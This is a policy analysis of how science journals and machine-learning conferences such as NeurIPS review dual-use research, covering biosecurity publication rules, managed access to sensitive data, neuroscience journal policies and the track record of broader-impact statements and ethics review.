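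Rappert finds the pattern odd because the United States spent billions more on biodefence after 2001, much of it on civilian research of the kind that ought to cause concern. He looks for an explanation in how reviewers define and assess risk. They usually try to predict the benefits and harms of one experiment at a time, but their guidance rarely says how to make or compare such predictions. Funders have the same experience as journals. Between 2009 and early 2014, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, flagged two grant applications to its funding committee for possible misuse, and the committee turned both down because of their scientific quality.

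The risk from a single experiment is easier to dismiss than the risk from a line of research, because each experiment may add only a little to what is already known. A learning algorithm would therefore be especially hard to catch if, as Byrnes expects, it came together from several insights that produced no impressive results on their own.

*COVID-19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* (2020) argues that biosecurity reviews can't adequately prevent the abuse of published virus genomes, partly because journals hardly ever reject papers over biosecurity concerns. It suggests that journals invite a wider range of experts to assess risky papers and publish their comments alongside the research. This could improve the reasoning behind reviews and let outsiders judge it, but it wouldn't keep dangerous details secret, and candid comments might point readers towards them.

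### Journals without a policy, and ways around the others

Many editors have had no written policy on dual-use manuscripts. The bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 randomly chosen life-science journals and received 155 replies, a response rate of 39 per cent. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) reports that 7.7 per cent of the journals that replied, or about 12, had a written policy, and 5.8 per cent had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use without having heard the term. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two different methods of peer review. The figures are rough because of the low response rate, and if uninterested editors were less likely to reply, the true share of journals with a policy was even lower.

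Hurst and Bobier published a newer comparison in 2025. They picked leading life-science and AI journals from two public rankings, Google Scholar Metrics and the Scimago Journal and Country Rank, and checked their editorial policies for provisions on dual-use research. About half of the life-science journals had a relevant policy, compared with 22 per cent of the AI journals.

The difference between the two surveys' figures, 8 and 50 per cent, may come partly from the choice of journals rather than a rise over time. Resnik's group drew its journals at random and asked their editors, whereas Hurst and Bobier looked only at top-ranked journals, where large publishers with common policies are likely to be overrepresented. The gap between biology and AI is more trustworthy, because Hurst and Bobier compared leading journals in both fields. However, the AI figure covers only part of the field,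 since machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. A policy on a website also does not show that anyone at the journal applies it.

At the 2008 meeting that Nightingale describes, editors were already uneasy about being the only gatekeepers. They wanted other people to examine risky work from the start of the research. Nightingale also thought international editors' organisations, such as the Committee on Publication Ethics, could use their influence to establish common voluntary standards.

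Representatives of major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher discussed the continuing lack of common standards at a World Health Organization meeting on 30 September 2025. *Governance of dual-use research*, WHO's report on the meeting, says that they compared author declarations, expert review and procedures for passing difficult cases to someone more senior. They disagreed about definitions, found that many researchers were unaware of the problem, and had trouble assessing work that involved new technologies such as AI. The report calls for more consistent assessment, more expertise in emerging fields, better education and tighter management of sensitive data and code.

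It also identifies alternative routes to publication as a weakness. The editors of 2003 had already noted in their statement that scientists also share results through seminars, meetings and "electronic posting", and they hoped that journals could encourage authors to communicate responsibly in those settings too. Journals can do little to enforce this, and common standards would solve only part of the problem. If every journal applied the same rule, the author whose paper the editor rejected before 2008 would have had more trouble publishing it in another journal, but could still have posted it online. Preprint servers do their own screening, so much depends on how well that screening works.

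### Managed access

A journal that has doubts about a paper often has no good option between publishing it in full and not publishing it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function Research of Concern* (2018) traces this partly to a 1985 US presidential directive, under which the government either classifies the results of fundamental research or leaves scientists free to publish them. The directive sets policy for federal agencies, so a journal may still cut material from a paper if the authors agree. In practice, editors have almost always published such papers in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety precautions.

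Managed access is meant to provide that middle option. The journal publishes the paper without its sensitive parts, which a trusted organisation releases to vetted applicants. Science did this in October 2025 for a paper on DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for sequences that could produce dangerous proteins. A team led by Microsoft found that AI design tools could redesign some of these proteins to evade the screening.

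The team began the project in late 2023 and followed a custom from computer security, where people who discover a flaw often keep it secret until there is a fix. They worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to test and improve the screening systems. They disclosed the problem only after the improvements were in wide use. Even then, publishing all the methods and data might have helped someone look for remaining gaps. Some of the government agencies, biosecurity bodies and policy experts who advised the team favoured full openness, while others favoured restraint.

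Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), an account by its chief scientific officer, describes how the team controls access to its data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the restricted material. Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the request is legitimate. The team sorted the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Approved users sign an agreement suited to what they receive, which includes a promise not to disclose it. IBBIS can lift the restrictions if the danger subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer do the job. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the scheme indefinitely.

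The H5N1 board had no such scheme available. The Microsoft team had kept its sensitive material confidential from the start, and had a custodian, rules and funding in place by the time Science published the paper. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. The company's account dates from the scheme's launch, so it is too early to show whether the committee makes good decisions or whether approved users keep their promises.

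Others want to use managed access for software as well as data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, draws on interviews with more than 20 experts. It recommends basing access on a tool's risk while giving legitimate scientists a fair chance to use it. It is aimed at funders, developers and the services that host the tools, who can control a model before any journal sees a paper about it.

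Data and software can be restricted this way because a paper can describe them without including them. Readers of the Science paper can learn that some redesigned proteins evaded the screening and that companies have improved it, without getting the files. Scientists who need to check the result can apply for the files, so the journal partly keeps its promise of reproducibility, but only for people the committee approves.

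Depositing material with a custodian would work much less well for a short learning rule. The imaginary cortex group could report that its network learns from very few examples and deposit the rule, but the rule is the discovery, and without it the paper would be little more than an announcement. If the group published the rule and withheld only its code, a competent programmer could soon write new code. Deciding who should have access would also be difficult, because only a limited number of people need the restricted data on DNA screening, whereas thousands of machine-learning researchers would have a legitimate professional interest in a better learning rule. The custodian would have to either admit most of them, which would leave the rule hardly secret, or turn away people with good reasons for asking.

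A confidentiality agreement would also be hard to enforce. If a similar rule appeared in an approved user's work two years later, it would be difficult to prove that the rule came from the restricted paper.

The DNA team also knew it needed the delay to give companies time to improve their screening. Once they had, the flaw was less dangerous and the team could discuss it. For a powerful learning algorithm, the equivalent fix would be a reliable way to build safe AI with it, and nobody knows how long that would take to find.

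Managed access might still help if the rule worked only with a long list of settings, a detailed simulation of brain cells or a large set of recordings. A custodian could withhold these, and other laboratories might need months or years to reproduce them. The authors would first have to work out which details were essential and leave them out of the preprint too.

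## Would a neuroscience journal flag a paper on how the brain learns?

The main neuroscience journals would almost certainly not flag a paper on how the brain learns under their published rules. A group with a theory of how the cortex learns might submit to Nature Neuroscience, Neuron, the Journal of Neuroscience, eLife or PLOS Computational Biology. Most of these journals have accepted some duty to look for misuse, but the people who wrote the rules had germs, toxins and other physical threats in mind.

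Nature Neuroscience comes under the Springer Nature policy, and Nature's *Editorial policies* already applied one set of rules in 2009 to every journal with "Nature" in its title. Neuron's editor signed the 2003 editors' statement. The Journal of Neuroscience belongs to the Society for Neuroscience, the field's main American association, whose *Authors of Scientific Communications* contains no dual-use clause. eLife's *Editorial Process* commits the journal to following the recommendations of the NSABB, the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers. PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice*, which dates from 2017 or earlier, sets out a policy for the publisher's journals.

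| Journal | What triggers a dual-use check | Who decides | AI or algorithms mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature Neuroscience | Information that someone could directly misapply to threaten health, safety, security, farming or the environment | The editors, with outside experts if they want them | No, but the list of threats is open-ended |
| Neuron | Under the 2003 statement, potential harm that outweighs the benefit | The editor | No |
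| Journal of Neuroscience | Nothing in the society's guidelines | The editor, for all papers | Only AI as a writing aid |
| eLife | A concern about life-science research, raised at submission or in review | The editors | Not as a hazard; authors must share algorithms |
| PLOS Computational Biology | An author's disclosure, a check at submission, or an alert from an editor or reviewer | The journal, sometimes with a PLOS dual-use committee | Only AI as a tool |

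The Society for Neuroscience's closest equivalent to a dual-use rule requires authors to identify unusual hazards in their chemicals, equipment or procedures, which protects whoever repeats the experiment. Otherwise, the society favours openness. It encourages preprints and wants methods described in enough detail for others to replicate them. It considers it unacceptable for an academic scientist to give an outside organisation a veto over publication, though a sponsor may have a short delay, perhaps 30 to 60 days, to read the manuscript and prepare a patent application. If the cortex group had promised to let an AI safety organisation approve its paper first, it would have to tell the editor, who could send the manuscript back for that reason.

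eLife could do even less about a dangerous paper. It reviews only papers that are already available as preprints, and it no longer accepts or rejects them after review. Its editors choose which preprints to review, so they could decline one that worried them. But if a reviewer noticed the danger later, the paper would already be online. Authors must also supply their code and algorithms. Editors can make an exception on legal or ethical grounds, but the authors must still provide documentation "that will precisely reproduce all published results". For a paper about a learning rule, that documentation would have to contain the rule. In 2022, eLife's ethics committee listed dual-use research among the topics it might explore.

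PLOS's policy borrows an NSABB definition that covers only biological research that someone could misuse to pose a biological threat. PLOS's newer guidance, *Publication ethics for editorial board members*, describes the concern more loosely, as a risk that someone could misuse the study for harmful purposes. Editors who see such a risk should pause peer review and contact the journal office. On its own, that description would cover a learning algorithm, but the guidance refers editors to the biosecurity policy for details, and that policy doesn't mention AI.

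### What the literature on dual-use neuroscience has worried about

Neuroscience has its own dual-use literature, mostly about what armies, police forces and intelligence services might do with knowledge of the brain. In its 2012 report *Neuroscience, Conflict and Security*, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, distinguished between improving the performance of a country's own forces and degrading that of its enemies.

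Drugs that incapacitate people are the most concrete worry, because a government has used one. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosolised drug related to the anaesthetic fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the drug. Better knowledge of how the brain controls sleep, fear or trust might lead to other such weapons. It might also help interrogators, who could use drugs to make prisoners more compliant or rely on brain scans as lie detectors, whether or not the scans worked.

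Military enhancement includes stimulants that keep soldiers awake and weak electrical currents, applied through the scalp, that might speed up their training. Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a machine, could help a paralysed patient move a cursor or a soldier control a drone. The Royal Society wanted professional bodies to teach neuroscientists about these possibilities early in their training.

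The Human Brain Project, a ten-year research programme funded by the European Union, issued an opinion on dual use in 2018. The opinion went beyond the usual division between civilian and military research to include political, security and intelligence uses. Of the older work, it comes closest to learning algorithms, because the project built brain-inspired computers and simulated robots as well as models of the brain. But it dealt mainly with who might use such technology and for what purpose, and didn't suggest that a theory of learning might be too dangerous to publish.

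More recent writing pays far more attention to AI, but to a different kind of AI. Pannu, Bloomfield and MacKnight (2025), in *Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models*, apply lessons from earlier dual-use research to models trained on biological data. Their paper appeared in PLOS Computational Biology, so at least one journal on the list has published on dual-use AI, though the hazard discussed is what a trained model can do in biology. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) names both AI and neurotechnology as fields that can produce research of concern. Its opening examples are reconstructed viruses, autonomous weapons and toxins designed with AI.

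None of these works singles out the brain's learning procedure as the hazard. This is understandable, because incapacitating drugs, lie detectors and brain implants all act on somebody's nervous system, so a neuroscientist can picture the misuse and the victim. Byrnes, however, worries that a theory of the cortex would help someone build a dangerous machine. The harm from that machine wouldn't obviously involve neuroscience, and people who study AI risk rarely sit on neuroscience editorial boards.

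### A real paper, question by question

Nature Neuroscience published a good test case in January 2024. *Inferring Neural Activity Before Plasticity as a Foundation for Learning Beyond Backpropagation*, by Song, Millidge and colleagues, addresses credit assignment, the problem of determining which connections in a network of cells contributed most to a mistake and should change. AI developers solve this with backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the network to calculate the gradient efficiently. Gradient descent then uses the gradient to adjust each connection.

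Song and colleagues propose that the cortex does something different, which they call prospective configuration. The cells first settle into the pattern of activity they ought to have had, and only then do the connections change to make that pattern more likely next time. In one family of models that works this way, each layer of cells tries to predict the next, and the network reduces the total prediction error:

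E = ½ Σ ‖x_l − W_l f(x_{l−1})‖²

Here x_l is the activity of the cells in layer l, W_l is the strength of the connections into that layer, f converts the previous layer's activity into a signal, and the sum runs over all the layers. During learning, the network holds the input and the correct answer fixed. It first adjusts the activities x to reduce E, then adjusts the weights W to reduce it further.

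The paper illustrates the difference with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing, but it can still smell the fish. Backpropagation reduces the expectation of sound partly by weakening connections that also support the expectation of smell, so the bear has a weaker expectation of smelling salmon on its next visit. Under prospective configuration, the network's activity settles into a pattern for salmon without sound before any connections change, and the network can compensate for the side effect. In simulations, prospective configuration learned better than backpropagation under several conditions that animals face, such as having few examples or seeing them one at a time.

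The paper is a more demanding test of dual-use review than most theories of the cortex because it offers a general learning method, reports that the method can learn more from limited experience, and compares it directly with the one behind modern AI. Nature Portfolio, which includes Nature Neuroscience, requires authors to complete a policy checklist before peer review. The table lists the questions that follow from Springer Nature's *Dual Use Research of Concern*, with answers for this paper.

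| Question | Answer for Song and colleagues | What would have to change for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Do regulations on dual-use research cover the study? | No | A government would have to regulate learning algorithms, or the journal would have to ask about unregulated risks |
| Which authority approved it, and under what reference number? | None, so the authors leave this out | Some authority would need the job of approving such work |
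| Does it report material that could do harm outside the laboratory? | No, it reports equations, simulations and comparisons with experiments | "Material" would have to include methods and code |
| Could someone directly misapply the information to threaten safety or security? | No | The journal would have to drop "directly" and consider what others might build later |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Yes, since the known risk is close to zero | The editor would need some estimate of the danger from a future AI system |

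In practice, the first question settles the matter. The American policies in force at the time applied to 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. Institutions could look beyond that list, but the government would not oversee what they found. Researchers whose work is mathematical have no reason to think these policies apply to them.

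The fourth question is the only one broad enough to catch the paper without new regulation, because a threat to "safety or security" could come from software. But the word "directly" excludes the paper, because a reader would need several further steps to do harm with prospective configuration. The reader would first have to make it work in very large networks. The settling step takes many rounds of calculation for each change to the weights, so the method is slow on ordinary computers. The reader would then have to use the method to build a capable system, and that system would have to be dangerous.

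A journal could add a question asking whether the paper describes a general learning method that needs much less data or computing power than the standard one. Song and colleagues would have to answer "partly", since their method needed less data in some small tests but not less computation. An editor might reasonably examine the paper further.

The same question would miss another well-known paper on the same problem in the same journal. In *Burst-dependent Synaptic Plasticity Can Coordinate Learning in Hierarchical Circuits* (2021), Payeur, Guerguiev and colleagues propose that cortical cells use rapid bursts of electrical pulses to signal how the connections below them should change. They aimed to show that known features of cells and synapses could support learning in deep networks. They didn't claim to have a better method than backpropagation, so they could honestly answer "no". If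 the cortex does use bursts this way, their paper might still be the more important step towards copying how the cortex learns. A question broad enough to include both papers, such as whether the work might contribute to a more powerful learning method, would also include much of computational neuroscience.

### The case for the present rules

The best defence of the present rules is that they fit what editors can know. The Society for Neuroscience's *Ethics Policy* starts from the belief that understanding the nervous system benefits human welfare, and research on learning lends this some support. Knowing how connections in the brain change could help doctors treat people who have had a stroke or who have trouble learning, but the harm depends on a chain of later discoveries that may never happen. The NeurIPS author checklist makes a similar allowance for foundational research.

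Specialists in biological risk also want to reserve the strictest checks for a small number of papers. *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (National Academies, 2025), which summarizes an April 2025 US workshop on the risks of publishing computational biology, places most such research at the low end of concern. Michael Imperiale, who served on the H5N1 board, told the workshop that most people who do this kind of review don't really know what the concerns are. He was talking about biosecurity, which has had two decades of policies and training. Neuroscience editors asked to judge the risk of future AI would have much less guidance.

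The medical argument for publishing is weaker than it looks. The H5N1 experiments also had a public-health purpose, and that didn't settle whether to publish them. The medical benefits of a paper like Song and colleagues' are also about as remote as its harms, since a theory of credit assignment is not a treatment. An editor who ignores the harms because they are speculative should give the benefits little weight for the same reason. The real justification for publishing is that the paper has no direct path to harm and that scientists are ordinarily presumed free to share their work.

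That justification holds only for what people know on the day of publication. Feilim Mac Gabhann of PLOS Computational Biology, who spoke at the workshop for a group working on systems biology and genetic engineering, warned that later developments can make published information dangerous. He suggested framing risk assessments as if-then statements. A neuroscience journal could adopt one for learning algorithms: if anyone shows that a brain-inspired method can train a large model with a small fraction of the usual data, then papers that improve the method go to extra review. This rule would exempt nearly every paper the journal receives now, but it would also miss the original theory, which would have been in print for years by then.

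## What did NeurIPS impact statements make authors say?

Machine-learning conferences have questioned authors about possible harms more directly than neuroscience journals have. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues made an early proposal to include this in peer review in *It's Time to Do Something* (2021), first published on a blog in March 2018. They complained that computing researchers wrote almost entirely about the benefits of their work in papers, grant applications and press releases. They compared this to doctors describing what a treatment cures without ever mentioning its side effects.

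Under the proposal, peer reviewers would insist that authors consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors would have to support their claims with citations and, ideally, would suggest technology or policy that could reduce the harms. In many fields, reviewers could start doing this with the next paper they review, without waiting for a conference to change its rules.

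Hecht and colleagues suggested deciding what was "reasonable" by starting with harms that had already received significant media coverage. That works for a paper on generating fake video, but less well for a new learning algorithm, because reporters can't have covered a danger that nobody has noticed. Newspapers now often cover the dangers of advanced AI, but a reviewer could raise those dangers against nearly any machine-learning paper, so doing so wouldn't help identify an unusually dangerous one.

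Under the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, conferences should still publish a finished paper even if its authors and reviewers agreed that it was harmful on balance. Reviewers should, however, be very critical of grant proposals likely to do more harm than good, since taxpayers shouldn't have to fund research that hurts them. Hecht and colleagues also thought that someone who kept choosing antisocial projects should find it harder to get a job or tenure, much as a plagiarist does. If a paper described a dangerous algorithm, that penalty would come after people had already read it.

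Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that researchers already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that some harms are easy to foresee, such as the effect of self-driving vehicles on jobs. The first reply shows only that authors should treat benefits and harms alike, which they could also do by leaving out both. Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to use the same phrases in paper after paper. They discouraged this but thought it was better than saying nothing.

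### The 2020 requirement

NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in early 2020 with its broader-impact statements. Authors had to cover bad consequences as well as good ones in a separate section that didn't count towards the page limit. The organisers asked reviewers to check whether the statement was adequate, but said they wouldn't reject a paper because of its statement alone. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review.

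From the first year, the conference's guidance allowed authors to write that the requirement did not apply to them if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". The second exemption would cover many papers on learning algorithms.

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compare the rule with older systems. University ethics boards check how a study will treat its human subjects, and research funders ask how a project will benefit society. Both usually do this before the research begins. NeurIPS asked a much wider question, about effects on anyone at any later date, and asked it after the research was finished.

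### What authors wrote

The fullest study of the statements is *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), which extracted them from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings and matched them with the authors' employers, countries and subject areas. The data don't include the thousands of papers that NeurIPS rejected that year, so they can't show whether those authors took the task any more or less seriously.

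The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". To count the authors who had opted out, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, then read the 361 shorter statements. They classed 185, or 10 per cent of the total, as opt-outs. Of the short statements, 74 were ambiguous. Some authors implied that the requirement didn't apply and then named practical uses for their work. The share that opted out is between about 7 and 11 per cent, depending on how one classes the ambiguous statements.

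The subject of a paper made much more difference than where its authors worked.

| Subject area | Accepted papers | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theory and optimisation together made up about 17 per cent of the papers but over 40 per cent of the opt-outs. Optimisation, the study of how to find the best settings for a system, includes methods such as gradient descent, so some papers on new learning rules belong there. Others fall under algorithms, deep learning, or neuroscience and cognitive science (69 papers). The average opt-out rate across the areas missing from the table works out at around 8 per cent. Most papers on general methods therefore included a statement, even though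 the guidance excused many of them.

Authors wrote more readily about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement. Synonyms of "strength" appeared in 60 per cent of statements, and of "limitation" in 37 per cent. They call this a crude proxy, since an author who writes that a method could help hospitals has named a benefit without using any of these words. A fifth of the statements contained no synonym of "negative", but this fifth probably includes many of the opt-outs, so it isn't the share that named only benefits.

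Nanayakkara and colleagues, whose results Ashurst and colleagues summarise, analysed the themes in a sample of 300 impact statements. Some authors left out negative consequences, said there were none, or mentioned them only briefly. Others discussed only what their work would do for their own technical field. Authors who discussed social issues usually chose familiar ones. Bias came up in 24 per cent of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21 per cent, and privacy in 19 per cent. The environment and the difficulty of interpreting AI systems each came up in 10 per cent, and effects on jobs in 6 per cent.

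The danger that Byrnes describes, a method that makes very capable AI cheap to build, isn't among these themes. Some of the 202 uses of the word "safety" that Ashurst and colleagues counted across all the statements could refer to it, but a word count can't show what the authors meant. Authors mostly named problems that their field already discussed, and they were unlikely to identify a new kind of danger in a short section written just before a deadline.

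### Why the statements were thin

Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. The vast majority of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the impact statement, and 84 per cent wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than 75 per cent believed that reviewers had ignored it, and almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would judge it.

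Some respondents working on theory felt that their results were so far from any use that writing an impact statement was guesswork. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote. Others objected to another burden on overworked researchers. But some supporters valued the thinking more than the text it produced, and one said the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". The survey is small, and Abuhamad and Rheault recruited people through social media and research channels, so those with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Its percentages are rough estimates for a conference that received more than 9,000 submissions.

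Time was probably not the only problem. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder required nanoscience grant applicants to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Most listed relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews they said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who had thought further ahead had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects. An author might also prefer to discuss harms that don't threaten an employer's business. Google alone had staff on 13 per cent of the 2020 papers, so the habits of a few companies could influence many statements.

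### The checklist and its exemption

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. Its programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The chairs replaced the section with a list of questions about good research practice, mostly about matters such as reproducibility. One question was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative social impacts. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and "no" was not in itself a reason to reject the paper.

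The checklist improved on the old rule by singling out harms, which gave authors less opportunity to fill the space with benefits. But any discussion of harms now counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page for social impacts, but as Ashurst and colleagues point out, authors could fill it with another experiment instead. The discussion could also appear anywhere in the paper, which made a study like theirs harder to repeat.

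In its guidance, NeurIPS (2022) tells authors to point out "a direct path to any negative applications" if they see one. Someone who improves an image generator might mention that people could use it to make deepfakes, convincing fake pictures or recordings of real people. But someone who develops "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" need not mention that it could help people train deepfake generators faster.

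A better optimiser helps whoever uses it, for any purpose, and its inventor knows no more than anyone else about deepfakes. If NeurIPS required a warning about them anyway, hundreds of papers a year would carry the same sentence and readers would learn to skip it.

However, the exemption covers almost exactly the kind of paper that could contain a dangerous learning algorithm. Gradient descent is a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks. The imaginary cortex group's rule is one too, at least once it runs on a computer, as is Song and colleagues' prospective configuration method. The exemption lets authors say less about harm because their method is general. In Byrnes's scenario, that generality makes the method dangerous, because one discovery would make every use of AI cheaper, including the worst ones.

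One can read the clause more narrowly. Its example is a small indirect harm, and NeurIPS may never have meant to excuse someone who believed that an algorithm could make powerful AI available to anyone with ten chips. NeurIPS also warned in its 2022 guidance that foundational research can still affect society. Its code of ethics, in the *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026), tells contributors to consider foreseeable ways their technology could injure or kill people, including through side effects and misuse. An author who already saw the danger would find support in these passages for mentioning it, but one who didn't would probably rely on the more specific sentence in the checklist guidance.

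That guidance has since become more permissive. A copy of the NeurIPS guidelines printed from the conference's website in April 2026 still has the exemption but not the warning about foundational research. The question about harms now begins with "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". Authors who identify a harm "could" discuss ways to reduce it, where the 2022 wording was "should".

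Under the other questions, authors whose main contribution is a new algorithm must make clear how to reproduce it, and should report how much computing power their experiments used. The question on safeguards covers only models and datasets that might be misused after release. The cortex group could therefore answer "n/a" on harms and on safeguards, but would still have to explain its rule well enough for others to run it. The small amount of computing power it used might alarm an informed reader, but would appear as a detail about reproducibility.

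NeurIPS has not always been consistent about how optional the discussion is. The *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* told reviewers that submissions "are expected to include" a discussion of potential negative impacts, although authors could answer "n/a" when asked about those impacts. The 2026 handbook requires the checklist but no section on broader impacts. The paper template from NeurIPS (2026) requires a sentence or two of justification even for an "n/a" answer, which makes it slightly harder to skip the question without thinking. Someone submitting a generic algorithm can still give the exemption as the justification.

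### Other conferences

The NeurIPS approach has spread to natural language processing (NLP). ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the field's main conferences, largely based its *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. It expects authors to discuss the limitations of their work and "any potential positive or negative societal impacts". That wording is looser than the NeurIPS question, since an author could satisfy it by discussing only benefits. But language research is often close to products people use, so its authors may find harms easier to name. In 2020, NeurIPS impact statements for language papers averaged 340 words, or 223 without one exceptionally long statement, compared with 166 for computer vision papers.

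The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's largest meetings, has used a similar question. In its guidelines, ICML (2024) asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative impacts, such as those on disinformation, privacy and fairness. The guidelines also mentioned a "direct path to negative applications", the idea on which NeurIPS bases its exemption, so a group with a new learning rule would face much the same test at either conference. Shared rules normally make it harder for authors to avoid scrutiny by submitting elsewhere, but these venues also share the test's weakness.

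### Reflection or box-ticking

Prunkl and colleagues hope that writing an impact statement will make researchers think about where their work leads, and that over time some will choose different projects. Defenders of the statements don't expect them to stop papers. Researchers know the technical limits of their methods better than outsiders, so they may notice a risk before regulators can. Collected, the statements could also show policymakers which risks the field agrees on.

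The 2020 experiment gives this view some support. Three-quarters of the theory papers included a real attempt at a statement, although their authors could have declined. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. It covered misuse, bias and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. Ashurst and colleagues also think it unfair to judge the requirement on one year, when authors had few examples to follow and little official guidance.

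Critics worry that a short compulsory section teaches researchers to treat ethics as something to add at the end. Prunkl and colleagues are sympathetic to the requirement but take this worry seriously. A paragraph by computer scientists on the future of society may be no better than a philosopher's paragraph on which algorithms are feasible. A statement that omits the main risk might also falsely reassure readers. Britain's national research funder dropped a comparable section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

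On the evidence from 2020, the critics are right that the typical statement was close to box-ticking. It was a few sentences long, written in under two hours by someone who thought nobody would read it. The defenders may still be right about a minority of authors, but none of these studies checked whether writing a statement changed what researchers later worked on. Hecht and colleagues' claim that stock phrases are better than silence is doubtful if those phrases make readers less likely to notice a serious warning.

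Even a perfect impact statement would draw attention to a dangerous learning algorithm. The GPT-3 paper discussed its risks at unusual length, and it was widely publicised and won one of the conference's best-paper awards. If the cortex group wrote that its rule might make powerful AI cheap, the warning could help a reviewer recognise the danger, but every other reader would also learn which paper to study. This is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. A confidential note to the programme chairs would avoid it, but the checklist can't be used for that because NeurIPS publishes the answers with the accepted paper.

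## What does ethics review do to the papers it flags?

A NeurIPS reviewer who sees a danger the authors missed can flag the paper for ethics review. Specialists in subjects such as privacy, fairness and law then comment on it. They usually ask the authors to discuss a risk or fix a problem with their data. The conference has very rarely rejected a paper because of what the specialists found.

### From flag to decision

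Suppose the imaginary cortex group had submitted its learning rule to NeurIPS in 2026. Under that year's handbook, the technical reviewers or the area chair, the researcher who oversees the reviews, could flag the paper for possible violations of the conference's code of ethics. A reviewer or chair who found the result alarming would have to connect it to the code before flagging the paper.

A flagged paper goes to ethics reviewers, who describe the risks they see and suggest remedies. The authors can reply, and the technical reviewers and area chair consider the comments when they discuss the paper. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers and scheduled most of the work for two weeks in July.

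Ethics reviewers can't reject papers, but in extreme cases the programme chairs, who run paper selection for the whole conference, may reject one on ethical grounds however good the science is. The 2023 NeurIPS guidelines instead gave this power to area chairs alone. NeurIPS says that when it has rejected papers for gross violations of the code, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. That works when the problem is a dataset or a missing discussion, but the cortex group could hardly revise its paper without removing the discovery.

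NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and when a paper is accepted, its authors may choose whether to publish its ethics reviews. This discretion would reduce the risk that a flag draws attention to dangerous work. But NeurIPS does publish the ordinary reviews of accepted papers and the discussions with their authors, so a technical reviewer's warning in them would become public if the paper were accepted.

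### What the code forbids

The NeurIPS code's two outright bans cover research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" and the circulation of work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. The code strongly discourages work that could deny people rights such as privacy, free speech or liberty. Most of its other clauses on social harm ask researchers to consider a risk, tell readers about it or take steps to reduce it.

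The cortex paper would breach neither ban. A better learning method might eventually improve missile guidance, but that would not be the paper's primary goal, and no general law forbids publishing a learning rule. A reviewer could cite the code's clause on foreseeable injury and death, but authors who had considered the danger and described it honestly would have complied with that clause.

The code's publication advice is stricter for trained models. Under the code, authors should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. Every submission should also include enough information to reproduce its results. Authors can often satisfy both clauses by restricting access to a model's weights, but a learning rule has no weights to restrict.

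NeurIPS can also investigate a paper after the conference and revoke its publication status, though too late to keep it from readers.

### The figures by year

According to the usual figures, the conference sent 13 papers for ethics review in the 2020 pilot, rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions. These numbers are less certain than the rest of the table because the organisers' later retrospectives do not repeat them.

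| Year | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 sent for review | About 0.1% | Four rejected, seven accepted on conditions |
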